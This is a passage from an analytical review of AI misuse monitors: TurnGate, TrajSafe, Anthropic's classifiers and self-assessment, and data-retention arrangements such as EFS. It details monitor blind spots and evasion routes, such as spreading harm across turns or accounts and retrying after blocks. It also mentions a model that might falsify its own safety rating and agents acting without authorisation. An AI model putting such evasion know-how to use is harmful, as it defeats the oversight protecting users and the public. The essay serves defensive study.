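The closure turn depends on what the assistant reveals, so a monitor that reads only the user's messages can't locate it. The timing of the check also matters. Ma and colleagues designed THRD to evaluate each reply after the user has received it and to use the judgment at the next exchange, reasoning that a single partly helpful reply rarely amounts to a complete violation. This works for the early steps of a harmful conversation, but at the closure turn the user already has everything they need before the judgment is used. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes checks that run before the assistant's model does. These can save the computation needed to write a reply, but they have to predict what it would contain.

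Reading the candidate response also delays the reply. Many assistants display text as they write it, but an operator that wants a decision on the finished reply has to hold it back until the monitor has read it. Shen and colleagues chose a small model, Qwen3-4B, partly to keep this delay short. Limited trials with models of up to 16 billion parameters showed no significant improvement.

### Sixteen thousand dialogues

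To train a monitor this way, Shen and colleagues needed conversations with a marked closure turn. They began with 400 harmful aims and 400 harmless ones, which they call seeds, split evenly between chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated adversary produced the harmful dialogues by conversing with GPT-5.2. The researchers kept up to 20 successful dialogues per seed, 8,000 in total, and cut each off at its closure turn.

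The 8,000 harmless dialogues are hard negatives, built from seeds that share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones but have innocent purposes. The same software gathered information until it had a full answer. A monitor therefore can't succeed just by blocking whenever the assistant finishes answering a technical question. In one example, the user asked about the sociology of drug trafficking over three exchanges. TurnGate let the conversation continue, while Qwen3Guard blocked it at the first exchange, a monitor that reads only the user's messages blocked it at the second, and GPT-5.2 blocked it at the third.

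A language model was given the aim of each harmful dialogue and labeled the turn at which the dialogue contained enough information to achieve it. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the label, and the researchers verified that the information one exchange earlier was not enough. These precautions are sensible, but they don't involve human experts in chemistry or security, who might choose a different turn.

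### Two stages of training

In the first stage, Shen and colleagues split every dialogue into separate decisions. Each training example pairs the conversation so far, including the candidate response, with the correct action, which is "block" at the closure turn and "pass" everywhere else. Higher-stakes examples count more, according to the penalties in the table.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its actions. TurnGate earns a reward for passing a reply before the closure turn and for blocking at it, and a penalty for each kind of mistake. Because a decision affects what can happen later, the training also passes credit backwards:

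*A*ₜ = *R*ₜ + γλ*A*ₜ₊₁.

Here *R*ₜ is the rescaled reward at exchange *t*, *A*ₜ is the credit the decision receives, and γ and λ control how much later rewards count. Two further terms keep the model close to what it learned in the first stage. All of this training uses recorded dialogues rather than a live user.

### What TurnGate caught

The researchers set aside 15% of the seeds for testing. That gives about 1,200 dialogues of each kind, but they are variations on only 60 aims per kind, so the results are less precise than results from 1,200 independent dialogues would be. Because the harmful dialogues stop at the closure turn, a miss here means the monitor never blocked.

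| Monitor | Harmful: blocked at closure turn | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed | Harmless: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2, history and reply | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, whole-dialogue labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
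| Qwen3-4B, closure labels, unweighted | 16.3% | 9.8% | 73.8% | 7.0% |
| TurnGate after the first stage | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |

Llama Guard 3 received the full conversation history and the candidate response, but it still passed almost everything. Giving a classifier more text evidently doesn't make it combine the evidence in that text. Shen and colleagues used the model's standard instructions, which are built around 14 hazard categories, and didn't tell it to look for conversations moving toward harm.

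Given the same information as TurnGate, GPT-5.2 blocked a similar share of harmless dialogues but stopped only 21% of the harmful ones, compared with TurnGate's 82%. The comparison favored TurnGate, which had trained on thousands of similar dialogues, while GPT-5.2 had only a short instruction to decide whether the latest exchange produced harmful content. GPT-5.2 had also written the replies, so it was checking answers it had not refused to give. A leading model of late 2026 with a better instruction might do much better.

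TurnGate identifies harmful conversations well but is much less accurate about when they become harmful. Half of its blocks on harmful dialogues came early. The reported scores imply that these came about two exchanges too soon on average, or a little less than halfway to the closure turn. The second training stage contributed to this. It reduced misses by 20 percentage points, but about two-thirds of the newly caught dialogues were blocked early and only a third at exactly the right turn.

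### Labels for whole dialogues

Labeling each dialogue as harmful or harmless takes less work than also marking the closure turn. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on such dialogue-level labels for comparison. The model missed 8.9% of harmful dialogues, half as many as TurnGate, but it blocked 62.9% of the harmful dialogues early and 39.1% of the harmless ones.

Much of this happens because the label marks a whole dialogue as harmful without marking which part made it so, and the opening questions look the same in harmful and harmless dialogues. Even an operator that doesn't mind early blocks would probably prefer TurnGate, which has a detection rate 9 points lower but wrongly blocks fewer than half as many conversations.

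Closure labels became useful only when training gave more weight to the decisions where mistakes matter most. When Shen and colleagues trained the same model on closure labels and weighted every decision equally, it missed 73.8% of harmful dialogues. Its combined score for safety and usefulness, with linear credit for early blocks, was 0.36, compared with 0.57 for the version trained on whole dialogues and 0.70 for TurnGate. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that training on whole dialogues is always worse than training on closure turns. The equally weighted model probably did badly because the correct action is nearly always to pass. A harmful dialogue contains one decision to block and a harmless one contains none, so a model can be right most of the time by hardly ever blocking.

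### Unfamiliar subjects

TurnGate did considerably worse on a subject that was missing from its training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Harmful dialogues missed | Harmless dialogues blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 20.8% | 7.1% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 50.3% | 13.7% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 41.2% | 26.1% |

TurnGate still caught about half of the harmful dialogues in the unfamiliar subject, so it must have learned something general about how harmful conversations develop. But an operator would need labelled dialogues for every kind of harm it worries about, not just chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated adversary also did better with repeated attempts, succeeding 26% of the time after one round and nearly 68% after five.

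Surprisingly, each single-subject version in the table, when tested on its own subject, blocked far fewer harmless dialogues than the main version, which had trained on both subjects. The paper doesn't discuss this difference. If the two halves of the test are the same size, using each single-subject version only on its own subject would wrongly block about 5% of harmless dialogues instead of 16.6%, and miss slightly fewer harmful ones. Running both versions on every conversation would lose this advantage, because each makes many more mistakes outside its subject. The operator would first have to sort conversations by topic, so a topic classifier would be useful even when the topic itself isn't restricted.

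### One harmless conversation in six

If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, TurnGate at the error rates measured in testing would stop about 82 of the 100 harmful conversations in every million and block about 166,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 block in 2,000 would stop a harmful conversation. Since each block ends the conversation, no general-purpose assistant could use TurnGate at these error rates.

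The calculation is too pessimistic, because Shen and colleagues chose harmless dialogues that resemble harmful ones, while most people ask about things like recipes or spreadsheets. If 1% of harmless conversations resemble harmful ones as closely as those in the test do, and TurnGate never blocks the rest, it would wrongly block about 1,660 conversations per million, and 1 block in 21 would be correct.

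Those 1,660 would be concentrated among chemists, security engineers and students of both subjects. The 16.6% rate would apply to these users in full, so someone who has 20 such conversations a month would lose about three.

The assumption that TurnGate never blocks an ordinary conversation is also optimistic. Its rate of wrong blocks rose from 2.6% to 26.1% when the harmless chemistry was unfamiliar, and recipes and spreadsheets are unfamiliar too. If it blocked 1% of ordinary conversations, the share of its blocks that were correct would fall to about 1 in 140. Shen and colleagues don't report a test on everyday chats. Such a test would be easy to run and more useful to an operator than any of the figures above.

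### Steering the reply

The damage from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) presents a monitor called TrajSafe that usually doesn't block. It reads the conversation so far and the new user message, then either does nothing or sends the assistant an instruction about how to reply. The instruction might be to ask what the user is trying to do, keep the answer general, suggest a safer goal or, as a last resort, refuse.

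TrajSafe is a 3-billion-parameter model that Guo and colleagues also trained with reinforcement learning. Half of the reward depends on how harmless the conversation turns out, and half on restraint. In a harmless conversation, the restraint score is 1 if TrajSafe never intervenes and below 0.3 if it intervenes at all. In a harmful conversation, the score is 1 for one or two interventions, lower for more, and 0 for none. Timing affects the reward only through its effect on the outcome, so training does not require a labeled closure turn.

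The researchers tested TurnGate on HarmAmp, their collection of 432 harmful and 446 harmless scenarios in 12 risk categories. Every harmful scenario requires at least three stages and more help than a web search would provide. A language model played the user in 132 harmful and 146 harmless scenarios that TurnGate hadn't trained on. When the simulated user put the whole harmful request in one message, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply in 9.8% of cases and GPT-5 mini in none. When the user spread the request over several exchanges, the rates rose to 86.4% and 14.4%.

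For each assistant, the table lists the share of harmful conversations in which it gave a harmful reply, followed by the share of harmless conversations in which it refused something unnecessarily. The guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, had the full conversation history, and when it flagged something, the assistant received a standard warning.

| Monitor | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
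| None | 86% / 9% | 42% / 21% | 14% / 12% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, without the reply | 30% / 55% | 14% / 62% | 6% / 53% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, with the reply | 37% / 32% | 20% / 35% | 11% / 17% |
| TrajSafe | 10% / 12% | 1% / 22% | 1% / 15% |

The two middle rows are the best available evidence for having a monitor read the candidate response, because Shen and colleagues didn't train a version of TurnGate that didn't read it. When gpt-oss-safeguard read the reply as well as the user's message, unnecessary refusals fell by between two-fifths and two-thirds, while harmful replies rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. This is roughly what we'd expect from Shen and colleagues' argument, since a monitor that can't see the reply has to block suspicious questions even when the reply would be harmless.

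TrajSafe doesn't read the candidate response either, yet it beat both versions on both measures. It doesn't have to predict how much the assistant will reveal, because its instruction influences that. With GPT-5 mini, the number of harmful conversations with a harmful reply fell from 19 to 1, and the number of harmless ones with an unnecessary refusal rose from 18 to 22. The average time per exchange with Llama rose from 9.6 seconds to 12.9 with TrajSafe, and to 18.3 with gpt-oss-safeguard.

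TrajSafe does raise false alarms. When Llama answered MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, TrajSafe intervened on 12.9% of them, but Llama's score fell only from 68.7% to 68.3%. Blocking those questions instead would have cut the score to about 60%, assuming Llama was as likely to get them right as any others. The losses were mostly in professional law and medicine, where TrajSafe sometimes mistook a written case for a real patient and advised seeing a specialist. The nurse asking about maximum doses would find that annoying, but could explain and carry on.

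The exam questions also bear on whether hard negatives exaggerate false alarms. TrajSafe intervened in only 5.4% of exchanges in HarmAmp's harmless conversations with Llama, although these were chosen to look sensitive. It intervened more than twice as often on ordinary exam questions. A monitor trained on hard negatives can apparently handle them well and still raise false alarms on material that nobody considered risky.

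Guo and colleagues' simulated users followed plans written in advance, so they were easier to handle than a person determined to get an answer. The assistants tested were also small or, by late-2026 standards, old. But other work supports the basic idea. *D-Judge* (2026), which rewrites the assistant's replies, also concludes that blocking individual turns isn't enough, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader move in safety research from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives. Shen and colleagues also name redirection as a future step for TurnGate.

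### Is a good check of the reply enough?

All of these monitors use the earlier conversation, but there is a serious argument that they shouldn't need to. Whatever path a user takes, the harm comes from something the assistant writes, so a good enough check of each reply would stop it.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) laid the foundation for this view in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They argue that safety training should focus on the assistant's output, because a user's intent is often impossible to determine. An earlier model, o3, gave full details in response to a question about setting off fireworks but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an unsafe answer scored zero however helpful it was. A general answer to an ambiguous question could still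 score well.

On prompts from real ChatGPT use that could serve a harmless or harmful purpose, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points, and on openly malicious prompts by 10. Of the unsafe answers about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's and 42.7% of o3's had moderate or high potential for harm. Judging the reply also has advantages that Yuan and colleagues don't discuss at length. The operator doesn't need to keep a record of anyone's earlier questions, and a chemist who asked something alarming an hour ago gets the same answer as everyone else.

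But even this policy depends on more than the reply. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model is supposed to refuse information it would otherwise give. If the user stated that intention in the second exchange, applying the rule in the tenth requires the conversation history.

Whether a reply is "enough to cause harm" depends on what the user already has. The seventh reply in the billing conversation is just "$432", and no check of that reply alone could identify it as tax advice. A checker without the history could stop every piece that might contribute to a harmful whole only by also refusing a great deal of ordinary chemistry. The models that labelled Shen and colleagues' dialogues had access to the user's goal, but a live monitor usually has only the earlier conversation to infer it from.

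GPT-5 mini, which presumably had similar training to GPT-5, gives some indirect evidence that the path of a conversation still matters when a model pays attention to its output. It gave no harmful replies to the single-message versions of HarmAmp's requests but did so in 14.4% of the longer conversations. Attention to output kept that figure far below Llama's 86.4%. OpenAI also seems to think the path matters. In September 2026 it said that for GPT-6 Astra it had improved its safeguards' handling of context across conversations, as one layer alongside the model's own refusals and its safety classifiers.

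The two benchmarks still leave room for doubt. HarmAmp used the classifier WildGuard to decide which replies were harmful. An operator that ran WildGuard in the same way on every candidate response and withheld whatever it flagged would get a perfect safety score by construction, so HarmAmp can't show that tracking the path is necessary. Llama Guard 3, which caught almost nothing in Shen and colleagues' dialogues, flagged 42% of exchanges in HarmAmp's harmful conversations with Llama when given the replies, so much of the harm there must be visible in a single exchange.

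Shen and colleagues' dialogues are a better test because the harm is spread more thinly, but the reply checks they tried were ready-made guard models and prompted language models. They didn't train Qwen3-4B on the candidate responses alone, with the same closure labels and two training stages. If that version came close to TurnGate's 82%, there would be little reason to read the history.

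## Anthropic's monitoring of whole conversations and of many requests

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has some direct evidence on whether a monitor needs to read more than the reply. Its original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) were two models, one that read only the user's input and one that read only Claude's output. They are named after the "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may help with, that Anthropic used to generate training examples. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring, first to both sides of a conversation and then to many conversations from the same customer.

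### Both sides of a conversation

Some harmful replies look harmless when read without the request, so checking outputs alone wasn't enough. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks a reply in batches of tokens as Claude writes it, reading each batch with the preceding conversation. Its rules cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

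Testers then tried to defeat both versions. A method counted as a serious weakness if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old pair and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, but the difference could be due to chance, because the old rate would have produced only about four in 226,000 attempts. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old output classifier, which may explain part of any real improvement.

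### A cheap first check

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so the final system runs a classifier of this kind on only a small share of traffic. A probe screens everything first. Like TopicScope, the probe uses numbers that the assistant's model has already computed. If *ψ*ₜ is the list of those numbers from every layer at token *t*, the probe's score is

*z*ₜ = *w* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*,

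where *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a learned number. The probe averages this score over recent tokens, so one odd word can't set it off. On a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

Cunningham and colleagues had only one label for each exchange, harmful or harmless. Shen and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a monitor on whole-dialogue labels, and it blocked far too early. If two replies begin with the same harmless sentences and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm towards 50% throughout the shared opening.

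They solved this by weighting each token in proportion to exp(*z̄*ₜ), where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score. A token with an averaged score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, and nobody has to mark where the harm begins. The same weighting might be worth trying on Shen and colleagues' dialogues.

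When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A false alarm from the probe therefore usually uses some extra compute but doesn't affect the user. This matters because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

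| System | Compute, relative to the old pair | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Queries refused in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. The final system's weakness rate is less certain because it is based on a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts.

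Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 by running the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and roughly 1 in 110 of those cases would have ended in a refusal. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But in the table, a later version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop didn't depend on the new design.

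A refusal rate of 0.05% is low even for long conversations. If all these refusals were mistakes and occurred independently, about 1.2% of harmless conversations with 25 exchanges would contain one. Newer models may wrongly refuse more often. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and accepted that this would block more harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the model's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

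OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage is a topic classifier, which checks only whether the content is related to biology. A biology student's conversation would go to the second stage at nearly every turn. That uses more compute, but the first stage doesn't have to recognise bad intentions.

None of this tests gradual drift directly. The testers were looking for methods that would produce many forbidden answers, and the classifiers cover a few kinds of weapon.

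### How Claude rates a conversation

Self-assessment, which Anthropic has used since June 2026, covers many more kinds of misuse. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain that after each reply the system gives Claude a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude's rating contains

- whether the user may have asked for something harmful;
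- the type of harm;
- a score for how urgently a person should review the conversation;
- whether Claude declined to help;
- one sentence giving the reason for the rating.

The user doesn't see the rating, and it doesn't become part of the conversation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system. Claude therefore judges the whole conversation afresh after every reply. Self-assessment is thus a full-history classifier that avoids most of the computation of rereading.

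A language model stores some of its calculations for each token in a KV cache so that it can reuse them for later tokens. When Claude finishes a reply, the cache already covers the whole conversation, so Claude only has to process the new instruction and write its rating. A separate classifier can't use Claude's cache, so for a 6,000-token conversation it has to process all 6,000 tokens instead of perhaps a few dozen. In real traffic, self-assessment added less than 2% to the compute.

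To train Claude for this task, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and write example ratings. Anthropic trained Claude to produce only the ratings, so it didn't learn to imitate the harmful messages in the examples. A second stage used reinforcement learning to reward ratings that had the right format and correctly identified the violation, its category and subcategory, and whether Claude had refused. It also rewarded priority scores close to the stronger model's.

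The ability seems to carry over to unfamiliar kinds of harm. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, Claude still caught nearly as many of those conversations as before, including more than 80% of the fraud. TurnGate missed between 41% and 50% of harmful dialogues in a subject it hadn't trained on. TurnGate is a far smaller model, and size appears to matter a great deal. In Anthropic's comparison of four models, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same 1% false positive rate.

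### Agreement with a stronger classifier

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It flagged 1% of the conversations that the stronger classifier had classified as harmless.

These figures measure agreement between two classifiers, so if both miss the same kind of slow drift, the 78% doesn't fall. This is a real possibility, because Claude learned to write ratings from a stronger model's examples and may have learned to miss what that model misses.

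Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80 of every 100 harmful conversations and raises no false alarms. Claude would catch about 62 of those 80. It might also catch anywhere from none to all of the other 20, so its true detection rate could be from 62% to 82%. The test would count any of those 20 that Claude caught as false positives, so the true false positive rate could be lower than 1%. Zhang and colleagues do report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

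Even so, these error rates are almost the same as those in the earlier false-alarm example, in which fewer than 1 alarm in 100 was real, so Anthropic needs a way to choose which flags a person should read.

### What the ratings found

凤凰网 reports that every night Anthropic groups the flags by organisation and passes accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to its safety team. An organisation with 1,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 10 false flags, and rarely more than 20. If it also had 30 harmful conversations, Claude would flag about 23 of them, and the total of 33 would stand out. A single harmful conversation would add at most one flag, which wouldn't stand out, but the priority score might still bring the conversation to someone's attention.

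Two of the cases Anthropic found involved this kind of volume. One customer using Claude through Anthropic's developer interface accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Anthropic reported them to the American clearing house that also receives Roblox's reports. In September 2026, self-assessment led the company to a group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to automate scams in which criminals gain victims' trust before taking their money.

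These discoveries are better evidence of practical value than the 78% figure, but they don't show how well Claude recognises a single conversation that drifts slowly towards harm. Self-assessment also found some cases where Claude, working as an agent, had done things the user hadn't authorised.

Counting flags works poorly for organisations whose ordinary work looks suspicious. A security company might exceed 20 flags every day without doing anything wrong. Anthropic can add a note to the assessment instruction that the customer has permission, for example, to look for flaws in a particular open-source program. Claude then passes work that fits the description and still flags other attacks. This is much more precise than raising the threshold for everyone, but Anthropic must know about the work in advance.

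### Can a misled model judge itself?

In self-assessment, the model that wrote the replies also judges whether anything went wrong. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that an argument or false story that persuades Claude to cooperate may also affect its rating. A separate moderation model may understand less, but the user hasn't been trying to persuade it.

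This objection is especially serious for long conversations. Self-assessment would have let ChatGPT report its conversation with Allan Brooks, but a model that had accepted his theory for weeks might have rated the conversation harmless.

The rating should be better than the reply because the instruction changes the task from helping the user to judging the conversation, and Claude has trained specifically for that task. Claude can also see what the finished reply revealed. But the 78% doesn't show how much these advantages help. Claude may have refused many of the flagged requests, and those should be easy for it to rate because it had already recognised the problem. A better test would use only conversations in which Claude gave harmful help, and compare its rating with that of a fresh copy of the same model reading the transcript.

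Anthropic addresses this mainly through how it uses the ratings. Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an additional layer of defence, so a conversation that fools Claude can still set off another monitor. The system also works offline, after the reply, so attackers don't know whether Claude has flagged them. When Anthropic tried using self-assessment to block conversations live, the success rate of attacks fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see when they were blocked and try again.

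That is a sensible use of an imperfect monitor, though the user already has the harmful reply when the flag appears. O'Shei's objection also still applies to cases that only self-assessment could have caught. O'Shei expects businesses to keep both Claude's own rating, for subtle misuse over several turns, and fixed controls that Claude can't be talked out of.

The difficulty is greater when Claude itself misbehaves, because a future model that would deceive a user in its reply might also falsify its rating.

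### Why zero data retention prevents linking

The nightly grouping works only if Anthropic keeps some information about each conversation. Under zero data retention, which many banks, hospitals and law firms prefer, the provider checks each request and then discards the request and the reply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, points out that a sophisticated attack can span several interactions that each look harmless.

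As an example, Pogorelec cites an operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. It targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials from one session to the next, and no single session contained the whole operation.

A monitor that doesn't link an account's requests can miss misuse that they would reveal together. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 is being misused, and one account sends a series of requests, each of which a misuser is twice as likely to send as an ordinary customer. One request raises the probability of misuse from 0.01% to 0.02%. If the requests are independent evidence, 14 of them raise it to 62%. A monitor that discards everything after each request starts again from 0.01% every time. One that keeps records only long enough to link 10 of the requests reaches about 9%.

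In principle, a provider could discard the text and keep only this running probability, much as Roblox's Sentinel relies on a pattern of scores. That would work if every request looked slightly suspicious, but not if the requests looked completely ordinary until someone compared them. A reviewer who had only the number also couldn't tell whether an alarm was justified.

### The 30-day rule

In April 2026 Anthropic completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. On 9 June, a new rule required businesses that used Claude Fable 5 or similarly capable models to let Anthropic keep their prompts and replies for 30 days, even if they previously had zero data retention. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

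Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and that detecting it requires records that automated systems can compare. Stolen credentials are another problem, because each request appears to come from a legitimate customer and only a change in the account's behaviour reveals the theft. Anthropic says it wasn't trying to collect training data and has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

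Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, health and legal firms objected that storing their data with Anthropic would violate privacy requirements, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

One practical objection was that a company may have to notify its customers and change its contracts if it lets another firm hold its data. Another was that rules may limit who can read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, so an Anthropic employee couldn't simply open a flagged conversation, even with a good reason.

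### Records in the customer's cloud

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Under EFS, a customer can keep the records of its traffic in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a moving window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and send any alerts to the customer.

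*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic opened a public beta of a system that looks for suspicious patterns. When the system finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team then looks up the transcripts in its own storage, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic also restored zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 for eligible customers until EFS was ready. Until then, it gave up linking those customers' requests, which it had said was necessary. It presumably decided that the risk from them was low enough, or that losing their business would cost too much.

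This arrangement is much more private than the 30-day rule. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies keep a copy once the data reaches the customer's storage, and that their employees can't review it. None of these companies uses it to train models or classifiers. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its systems.

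But EFS offers less privacy than the original form of zero data retention. As The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Stored records, unlike deleted ones, could be stolen or demanded in a lawsuit. EFS also mainly benefits the company that pays for Claude. An employee who asked Claude at work about a medical problem might rather have a stranger at Anthropic read the conversation than the employer's security team.

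### What detection may lose

EFS can link requests, so it should detect more than was detected under zero data retention, but it has some disadvantages compared with records held by Anthropic.

The most obvious problem is that the alert goes to the customer, who may be the culprit. An alert might have helped the customer with more than 100,000 violations find the users responsible if it was running a service for the public, but if the company itself was responsible, the alert would have warned it that its violations had been detected. Large banks are unlikely to be criminal enterprises, and Anthropic can limit eligibility for EFS, but a small group misusing the model inside a legitimate company could include someone who reads the alerts.

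Linking requests may also become harder when misuse spans several customers. An operation that used stolen credentials from five companies would leave a fifth of the evidence in each company's storage. In the earlier example, 14 requests from one account raised the probability of misuse to 62%, but three requests in one company's records would raise it to less than 0.1%. Anthropic's automated systems might be able to compare patterns across customers without revealing any text, but this would be harder where Amazon or Google runs the safeguards.

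The people who review the alerts will also have less experience of misuse. Anthropic's reviewers would see cases from many customers and could learn what a new kind of attack looks like, while a hospital's security team might see one real case a year. Anthropic will learn less too, because it can't train classifiers on conversations from EFS and has to rely on what customers tell it. Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has helped improve the company's other classifiers.

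One advantage customers have as reviewers is that they know their own work. A bank can quickly find out whether an employee had permission to test its payment system, while an outsider with the same transcript might have to guess. This knowledge is especially useful for hard negatives.

But they need the staff to do it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to handle the queue of alerts. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a false positive rate for them. If EFS flagged 1% of harmless conversations, as self-assessment does, a bank with 20,000 conversations a day would receive about 200 false alerts daily. EFS looks for patterns across requests and for a narrower range of serious misuse, so it should produce fewer false alerts, but even 20 a day would be a lot for a small hospital to investigate.

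OpenAI has proposed a slightly different arrangement called Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Like EFS, it looks for misuse across related interactions, and the data can stay on the customer's own systems. OpenAI can instead store the data encrypted with keys that the customer controls. The system is meant to send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, without the prompts or replies, whereas ChatGPT's safety summaries are written notes about a user.

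Sending the signal to the developer avoids relying on the customer to report its own misconduct. But OpenAI would have to decide whether to restrict an account without reading the conversations that caused the alarm. If most alarms are false, it would need the customer's help to tell which ones are real, and a dishonest customer would say they were all false.
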